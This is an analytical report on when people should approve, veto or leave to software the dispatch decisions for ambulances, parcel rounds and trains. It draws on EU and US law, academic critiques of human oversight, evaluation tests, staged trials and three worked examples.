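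In the ride allocation case, drivers wanted information, and the court ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind their automated decisions. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to disclose nothing. The ruling doesn't require Uber to employ dispatchers. Uber can keep matching drivers automatically if an Article 22 exception applies, and the contract exception most obviously fits, since nobody could match thousands of riders by hand. Automatically cutting off a driver's income is harder to defend under that exception, because those decisions are far fewer and a person has time to look into each one.

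### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, lets platforms use software to allocate work, but Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. An app that automatically blocks a courier for the rest of the week after ten declined orders probably breaks this rule. Automatically offering the courier fewer orders is a harder case, because it could hurt their income just as much without formally restricting the account.

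The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect workers. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, and those staff must have the competence and authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, a protection that the other two laws don't spell out.

Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision and a person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. These rules apply to decisions that software has "taken or supported", so a platform can't avoid them by having a person approve the software's decisions.

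The directive covers only digital labour platforms, including those whose workers are employees. A traditional haulier that plans its own drivers' rounds would normally be outside it, though the GDPR would still apply.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted only three countries in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, leaving out Lithuania.

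Some other member states are far behind. Germany had published no draft law by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The Czech government has a draft, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027. A courier in a country without such a law generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because directives bind states rather than companies. The courier can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

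### The United States

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes US privacy law as a set of state statutes with no comprehensive federal law. State and local governments run the 911 centres, so any requirement that a person approve a dispatch would usually come from a state law, a local policy or a contract with the software's supplier. A federal agency can describe a 911 tool as decision support without creating a duty for anyone to check it.

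Commercial dispatchers must follow the same rules whether a person or a program plans the work. Federal law, for example, limits truck drivers' hours, and a trucking company may not require or permit a driver to exceed those limits. The company can't excuse an illegal shift by blaming the software that planned it.

California comes closest to the European approach. From January 2027, its privacy rules will give people rights over technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including some about employment. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. European regulators use a similar test to decide whether human involvement is merely token. But California's rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a city's 911 centre.

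### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", as Green writes in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, and make it easier for agencies to escape blame for the harm those algorithms cause.

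Suppose an ambulance service won't accept a system that misjudges more than 5 calls in 100, and a supplier offers one that misjudges 8. The managers buy it because they expect dispatchers to catch half the errors, which would leave 4. The dispatchers catch only a fifth, which leaves 6.4. The service now exceeds its own error limit, using a system it would have rejected without the promise of human review.

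Green's argument depends on how many errors the reviewers catch and whether the promise of review changed the decision to buy the software, both of which an operator can find out. The experiments on automation bias support the first part, at least for busy people using software that is usually right. The second part is harder to show, because a service might have bought the same software without an oversight rule and had nobody watching it.

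Green wants the software supervised, but proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew with a situation they didn't understand.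 Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

A dispatcher who approves 400 recommendations a shift is in a similar position. If one recommendation sends an ambulance to the wrong town, the log shows the dispatcher's name, but it may not show that the correct address was three screens away or that managers had set a target of ten seconds per approval. Something like this happened in London in 1992, when some managers blamed ambulance crews for misusing a system that had many other faults.

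Legal responsibility falls less heavily on the dispatcher than public blame does. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work, although a dispatcher can still lose their job. Many American states also protect 911 centres and their staff from claims over ordinary negligence, so a harmed patient may receive no compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it harder for software suppliers to shift liability to others. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Suppliers will be liable for injuries that defects cause, even if they weren't negligent. A mistake by someone else, such as a dispatcher, won't reduce what the supplier owes an injured person. The patient still has to prove that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a faster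 ambulance would have helped. In technically complex cases, courts can presume part of what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

Some dispatchers deserve blame, such as one who ignores a clear warning in order to finish a private phone call. To judge whether a dispatcher is to blame, an investigator has to know what was on the screen, how much time the dispatcher had and whether they were really free to disagree with the system. The logs that the AI Act will require should help, but only if they record what the system displayed as well as who clicked.

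### The case for requiring a person anyway

Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others. A person can keep work going when the system fails, explain a decision, slow down a process that moves too fast, or treat someone with respect. The professors criticize many existing rules, but they want lawmakers to decide which of these jobs the person is there to do and regulate accordingly.

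Human review works well for deactivated drivers, because a driver accused of fraud needs someone who will listen to an explanation, and that person has days to check it. It works less well when an ambulance dispatcher has ten seconds to decide, because the patient gets no explanation and no chance to object. In that setting, dispatchers are mainly useful for catching errors or taking over when the system breaks down, and an operator can measure how well dispatchers do both.

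Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that human overseers are unreliable but thinks better institutions can deal with the problem. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes that lawmakers treat overseers as democracies treat officials, whom they don't simply trust to behave well. Lawmakers could require overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups and answer to someone who checks their work. Group decisions would be too slow for dispatching individual ambulances but practical for a weekly review of the software's mistakes.

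Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, so a human reviewer isn't supposed to make up for bad software. That answers part of Green's objection in principle, but how much it answers in practice will depend on whether regulators enforce the accuracy requirement as strictly as the oversight requirement.

On balance, the evidence supports requiring one person who can stop the software and another who can hear complaints, but not a general rule that a person must approve every dispatch. If lawmakers do require approval, they should also require the operator to report how many wrong recommendations its dispatchers catch and how many good ones they overturn. Article 14 doesn't require those figures, though forthcoming technical standards could.

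## How should an operator choose for a particular decision?

An operator should choose an arrangement separately for each dispatch decision. It can use seven tests, most of which it can run in its own control room, to rule out some arrangements and identify others worth trying. It can then use a staged trial to decide whether to give the software more or less authority.

Before testing anything, the operator should write down what the decision is, who makes it now and what happens if nobody acts. "Assigning ambulances" is too broad, because it includes setting the priority as well as choosing the vehicle. "When an ambulance becomes free and several low-priority patients are waiting, the dispatcher chooses who gets it" is narrow enough to test.

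### Seven tests

| Test | What to measure | Result that should worry an operator who wants to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Average and worst harm, and how much of it staff can undo | Grave harm that nobody can undo |
| Time available | Time left for checking, against the time a proper check takes | A check fits easily, so speed is no reason to skip it |
| Volume | Hours of checking needed in the busiest hour | Few enough decisions for one person to consider each |
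| Written goal | How often the software's formula agrees with experienced staff who have the same facts | Staff agree with each other but not with the formula |
| Private information | Share of decisions in which a missing fact changes the best choice | A large share, and no way to enter the facts |
| Detectable errors | Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and of good ones they overturn | Reviewers catch many and overturn few, so removing them loses a real safeguard |
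| Fallback | Jobs an hour that staff can dispatch by hand in a drill | Too few to keep the service going |

The cost of an error depends on whether anyone can still reverse it. The expected harm per decision is

$$H=e\left[u\,h_u+(1-u)\,h\right]$$

where $e$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, $u$ is the share of those that staff undo in time, $h_u$ is the cost of an error they undo and $h$ is the cost of one they don't. Suppose software sends the wrong van in 2 percent of cases. Turning the van around early costs 6 minutes, and finding out at the customer's door costs 60. If staff catch 80 percent early, the expected harm is 0.02 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60), or about 0.34 minutes per job. If they catch none, it is 1.2 minutes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, likewise argue that irreversible tasks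 need tighter controls than reversible ones. An average can hide a rare disaster, so the operator should also write down the worst plausible error.

The operator should measure the time available from when the recommendation appears to when the decision stops being useful. It can then time staff as they check recommendations properly, and take the time needed to complete nine out of ten checks as its estimate of how long a check takes. A short deadline can also rule out the software. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* describes a busy London route on which staff have three minutes to let another train go ahead of one held up at Elephant & Castle. The planning software works to a five-minute window, so the signaller has to decide.

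An operator can estimate the checking workload by multiplying the number of decisions by the time each check takes. If 90 decisions arrive in the busiest hour and each check takes 40 seconds, one reviewer spends the whole hour checking and can't answer the telephone. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can manage effectively. For AI, it is the number of systems a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes.

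An operator can test whether the software's formula captures its goal by showing five experienced dispatchers 50 pairs of past plans, with all the facts, and asking each dispatcher separately which plan is better. If the dispatchers agree with each other 90 percent of the time but with the formula only 70 percent of the time, the formula probably leaves something out. If they agree with each other only 60 percent of the time, they disagree about the goal, and a manager should settle it whether the software or a dispatcher makes the decision.

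To measure the effect of private information, staff can note every relevant fact that the software lacks, and the operator can then rerun the software with those facts. If staff find such a fact in 30 of 200 decisions, but it changes the best choice in only 12, the relevant rate is 6 percent. That rate will fall if staff get a quick way to enter the facts.

An operator can plant errors to measure how many mistakes of each kind a reviewer catches. Staff also need to practice the manual fallback, because they tend not to know how fast they can work by hand until they try.

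### When the tests conflict

The hardest case is a decision that has serious consequences but must be made too quickly for anyone to review. Adding a reviewer who has no time to check the decision doesn't make it safer, but an operator has some better options.

One option is to let the software take only actions that people can reverse. It could send an ambulance at once to a suspected cardiac arrest, and a dispatcher could recall the vehicle a minute later. It would need a person's approval to cancel an ambulance or lower a call's priority. The drawback is extra journeys, which in Copenhagen would have come to about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

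People can also make the decision in advance. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German task force on rail reliability, wants railways and train companies to agree plans for likely disruptions. Each plan would set out which trains run, where they turn back and how normal service resumes, and staff could activate it at the press of a button. Munich's suburban railway already uses some of these plans. With a plan in place, staff don't have to weigh every train company's interests in the first five minutes of a breakdown, but they still have to recognise which plan fits.

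A separate safety system can reduce the harm a fast decision could do. In railway signalling, equipment called interlocking prevents conflicting routes for two trains, so software that picks the wrong train to go first will usually cause a delay instead of a collision. The separation isn't perfect. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, describes an automatic route-setting system whose designer added a rule to delay the operation of a level crossing, without realising that the interlocking already delayed it.

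Volume and private information also often conflict. A parcel depot may make thousands of decisions a day, and its drivers may know things about many of them that the software doesn't. The depot can ask drivers for facts instead of having anyone approve each decision, because once one driver reports a closed road, the software can use the report for every van.

If the software's errors are serious and reviewers can't detect them, requiring their approval adds little protection. The operator then has to compare the software alone with the person alone and use whichever does better, or buy better software.

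I would treat the fallback test as a strict limit. If staff can't maintain acceptable service when the software fails, the operator shouldn't automate the decision, however well the software does on the other six tests. Available time also limits any arrangement that relies on review. The other results are matters of degree, so an operator can trade one against another.

### How published frameworks compare

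Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks into three levels of risk and three of complexity. They would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks such as approving routine time off. In complex, high-risk tasks such as medical diagnosis, a person would decide and the AI would challenge the person's reasoning. For many of the tasks in between, they want people and AI to work together. They also consider preferences, since a patient may want a nurse even when software is just as accurate.

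Risk is close to how serious an error would be, and complexity overlaps with the tests for a written goal and private information. But the scheme omits time, which Afroogh and colleagues leave to future research, so an operator can't use it to settle a decision that is both grave and urgent. It also doesn't sort tasks by whether the person or the software is better at them. This is surprising because they cite the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which relative ability mattered much more than the type of task.

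Afroogh and colleagues say their framework still needs validation in particular fields, and one of their suggestions shows why. Drawing on healthcare research by Dai and Singh, they suggest leaving AI out altogether for patients at intermediate risk whose condition is very uncertain. Some patients waiting for an ambulance in Sweden might fit that description, yet dispatchers there chose somewhat better with AI advice.

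*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) covers power grids, railways and air traffic. It describes three ways of working: a person keeps full control with the AI's help, the two share decisions, or the AI runs simple functions alone while a person coordinates them. It argues that no single division of work suits every setting, and that people must be able to step in at a lower level of automation after a fault.

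Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, a tool used in a power grid's control room. It gives operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They would consider giving such a tool more control only after it has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. This is a good argument for introducing software in stages, but they don't say what error rate would count as reliable. Using the framework to describe an existing tool also doesn't test the framework.

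EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classifies AI systems by how much authority they leave to the person. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent in dispatch.

| Level | The person's authority | Equivalent in dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Full | Software estimates travel times |
| 1B | Full | Software recommends a van |
| 2A | Full | Software sends the van, and the dispatcher can check and reverse every decision |
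| 2B | Partial | Software and dispatcher divide the jobs and change the division during the day |
| 3A | Limited, after an alert | Software runs the fleet, and the dispatcher steps in when an alarm sounds |
| 3B | None | Nobody watches |

These levels help an operator describe a veto arrangement honestly. If the dispatcher has a stop button but only has time to look at decisions that set off an alarm, the arrangement is closer to level 3A than 2A, though the service might call it 2A because of the button.

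The levels help determine how much evidence EASA expects from an applicant, not which level suits a task. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Operators can use the tests for time, volume and detectable errors to answer that question with numbers.

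EASA also warns applicants against splitting a system into very small functions when they classify it, and it gives the whole system the highest level that applies. Similarly, an operator that tests programs one at a time should also assess them together. If one program sets a call's priority and another uses that priority to send the ambulance, each may pass its own tests even though no person has considered the call.

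Trials and experiments support the view that the best arrangement depends on the task. They also support the tests for time, private information, detectable errors and a fallback. The cutoffs for those tests are matters of judgement, as are the weights an operator gives to a late parcel or a frightened patient. No study seems to have compared operators that used such a framework with operators that didn't, so it is better for deciding which arrangements to test than for making the final choice.

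### Testing in stages

The operator should set the thresholds for moving forward or back before it sees any results. At each stage, it should keep enough information to reconstruct the decision later.

| Stage | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Software decides past cases | The data available at the time, the software's choice and the outcome |
| Silent run | Software decides live cases, but nobody sees its choices | Both choices, the software's version and confidence, the time taken and the facts the person used |
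| Randomised advice | Staff see advice in some cases, chosen at random | Who saw advice, whether they followed it, their reason if not, and the outcome for everyone affected |
| Narrow automation | Software decides one class of cases, except for a random share | Every decision and reversal, complaints, harm, and results in the random share |
| Monitoring | Staff check a fixed random sample | Errors by kind of case and group of people, changes to the software or the service, and drill results |

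Replaying past cases is cheap and harmless. According to Richta (2023), Deutsche Bahn's team began developing its train assistant in 2016, using recorded traffic between Offenburg and Basel, and started the first live trial on Berlin's suburban railway in October 2020. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, the Swedish ambulance team also started with old records, developing its models on calls from 2016 and 2017 and extracting another year of records only after settling its methods. Many projects stop at this stage, including most of those Lee and colleagues reviewed.

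In a silent run, the software works with live data, some of which is late or missing. The run should last long enough to include some bad days. The informative cases are those in which the software and the dispatcher disagree. Suppose they disagree in 150 of 1,000 decisions, and the software's choice is better in 90, the dispatcher's in 45 and neither in 15. The software did better overall, but the operator should review the 45 before going further. If 30 of them involved road closures that were missing from the software's data, the operator has found a type of decision to leave to people.

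The operator also needs to know how the rejected choice would have turned out. The Swedish trial was unusually well suited to this because the system calculated and stored risk scores even when it did not display them, and most of the waiting patients later had their vital signs measured. Spangler and colleagues could therefore judge the model's choice and the dispatcher's by the same standard.

Randomising the advice shows whether it changes what people do, but the operator must choose what to randomise. When a dispatcher compared the same patients again, the Swedish system was designed to assign the comparison to the same group as before, but the dispatcher could get a new random assignment by adding another patient. Randomising whole shifts would make this harder. Deliveries on one round affect each other, so a parcel company should randomise whole rounds. Similarly, a railway should switch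 the advice on or off in neighbouring areas together.

The trial also has to be large enough. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

cases, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of right decisions without and with advice. Spangler and colleagues expected a rise from 65.3 to 70.3 percent. By this formula, they needed about 1,370 queues in each group, or more than 2,700 in total. Their target of 1,500 would have given them only about a 55 percent chance of detecting the effect.

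If advice helps and the software does at least as well as people in some identifiable class of cases, the operator can automate that class. It should pick the class using half of the trial's data and confirm the result on the other half, because one of ten classes may look best just by chance. It should also keep sending a random share of those cases, perhaps 5 percent, to people, so that it can keep comparing them with the software and they stay in practice.

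After that, the operator has to watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as calls, roads or working habits change. In Sweden, a monitoring committee tracked how closely the risk scores matched patients' later condition, without looking at each patient's group. It suspected a decline early in the trial, and the team retrained the model on newer data. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends that people who hand over a routine task review at least a sample of the results. Weiss also points out that automated solutions fail when conditions change, and people then have to work closely with the software again.

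A simple alarm is enough to start with. If the software is wrong in 3 percent of cases, staff who check a random 200 decisions a week should find about 6 errors. If they investigate whenever they find 12 or more, chance alone will cause roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles, each week's sample has a slightly better than even chance of setting off the alarm, so staff will usually notice within two or three weeks. This works for common errors, but detecting an error that happens once in 10,000 decisions requires incident reports and a search for near misses.

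Operators tend to find it easier to extend the software's authority than to withdraw it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep handing more work to AI. It recommends keeping a register of every task a team has handed over, with the reason and the results so far, and making it routine to take a task back, so that nobody is embarrassed to do so. Teams should record error rates, review times and how often reviewers approved mistakes, and use these figures to decide whether to give the software more or less authority.

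It also helps to set a deadline for evaluating the software. The German task force's plan for overloaded rail hubs requires DB InfraGO to measure each change's effect within six months of introducing it, and the partners will withdraw or replace changes that don't demonstrably work. Those changes involve matters such as where trains stop, but the same rule would suit dispatch software. An operator might write: "After three months, extend if the software's error rate is no higher than the dispatchers' in the random share and no error has caused serious harm. Suspend if the alarm sounds two weeks running, or after one serious error that staff could not reverse."

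The thresholds should be set for results that matter to the people served. Zieger and Richta's example target for the train assistant is that at least 90 percent of its calculations at peak times should come within 10 percent of the best possible plan. This tests the optimiser well, but it doesn't show whether trains arrive sooner. Dispatchers in the pilot could also rate each recommendation with an anonymous thumbs up or down, but a thumbs down with no reason leaves developers to guess what was wrong.

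### Three decisions

The entries below are judgements, based on the evidence for each kind of work.

| Test | Next ambulance for a low-priority patient | Order of parcel stops | Which of two trains waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Occasionally grave | Usually minutes, easy to undo | Delay that can spread |
| Time available | A few minutes | Hours before departure, seconds on the road | A few minutes |
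| Volume | Low | Very high | Moderate, with bursts |
| Written goal | Disputed | Mostly | Mostly, within one area |
| Private information | Often | Often, and the driver has it | Sometimes, about crews and trains |
| Detectable errors | Few | Blocked roads but not long routes | Missing facts but not poor plans |
| Fallback | Dispatchers who still choose every day | The driver and a map | Dispatchers who still choose every day |

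When several patients are waiting for the next ambulance, the software should recommend one and the dispatcher should choose. The Swedish trial averaged fewer than two comparisons between patients a day, so the number of decisions is no reason to remove the dispatcher. Dispatchers also have to notice when distance or conditions at the scene matter more than medical risk.

But they should use the advice differently. After checking for such facts, a dispatcher should follow a recommendation marked as confident unless they can name something the model doesn't know, in which case they should record it. The trial suggests that overriding confident recommendations caused most of the harm, but this was a later estimate, so the rule still needs its own test.

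Selective automation would become the better choice if a new trial showed that it sent the ambulance first to more of the sickest patients without increasing serious harm to those who waited. In that trial, the software would send the ambulance automatically when its confidence was high, after the dispatcher's check. The Swedish figures suggest a gain of 7 or 8 points in those cases. Detecting that gain would take roughly 1,000 high-confidence cases, or more than 2,000 queues in all, so several regions would have to take part. The service would also need a legal basis for letting software decide alone. If a larger trial of advice found no benefit, the service should switch the advice off.

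The trial team should look separately at patients with fever or breathing difficulties. The model tended to give both groups higher priority than dispatchers did. Of the 41 complaint types, only these two still helped to predict how ill a patient was after taking the risk score into account, so the model may be overrating or underrating how ill these patients are.

The software should set the order of parcel stops without anyone's approval, and the driver should be free to change it. A depot with 100 vans making 120 stops each has 12,000 stops a day, and approving them at ten seconds each would take more than 33 hours. A dispatcher at a desk would also know less about most of those stops than the driver does.

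The driver should be able to skip or move a stop with one tap and a short reason, and the software should then recalculate the rest of the round. The company shouldn't penalise drivers for the number of changes they make. It should measure breaks, injuries and working hours as well as minutes per parcel, because Tomašev and colleagues cite growing research linking software management of ride-hailing and logistics workers to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

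The evidence for this arrangement is weaker than for the ambulance, since the Shanghai study compared couriers' routes with computed ones that nobody had driven. A company could test the arrangement by randomising whole rounds, so that drivers get the computed order on some days and an unordered list on others, and timing both. If drivers with the list finished sooner in some districts without working harder, the company should let them set the order there. If drivers' changes to the computed order wasted time, the company should improve the plan or explain it better, but still let them change the order for safety or when a gate is locked.

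For deciding which train waits, Deutsche Bahn's plan is right for now. Dispatchers would accept or reject the software's recommendations inside the main control system. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the assistant remains advisory and now covers four busy corridor regions, including the Frankfurt area.

More automation is possible. British software called Automatic Route Setting has chosen the order of trains on some lines for decades. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested it with experienced signallers in a realistic simulation of normal and disrupted running. The signallers reported less workload with more automation in both conditions, and their performance varied least when the software set the routes. But the researchers had found in earlier interviews that the software did not reduce workload during disruption,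 so the simulation may have been easier than real disruption.

The next step in Germany would be a veto arrangement for routine conflicts, in which the software's order takes effect unless the dispatcher stops it within perhaps two minutes. Dispatchers would still decide during major disruptions, using the plans agreed in advance. DB InfraGO should take this step if a trial that provides the advice on some days and not others shows less total delay on the days with advice, and if shared crews or trains rarely lead dispatchers to reject routine recommendations. It would first need to give the software data on which journeys share a crew or train, or exclude conflicts where sharing is likely.

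The trial should also count delay outside the area that the software controls. The optimiser plans 20 minutes ahead in most places. Neighbouring areas can exchange their results, but Zieger and Richta acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best plan for the whole network. The German task force found the same weakness in human dispatching, where regional control centres optimise for their own regions. If trains leave one area sooner but then wait outside the next, DB InfraGO should keep the software advisory and fix the coordination between areas before trying again.
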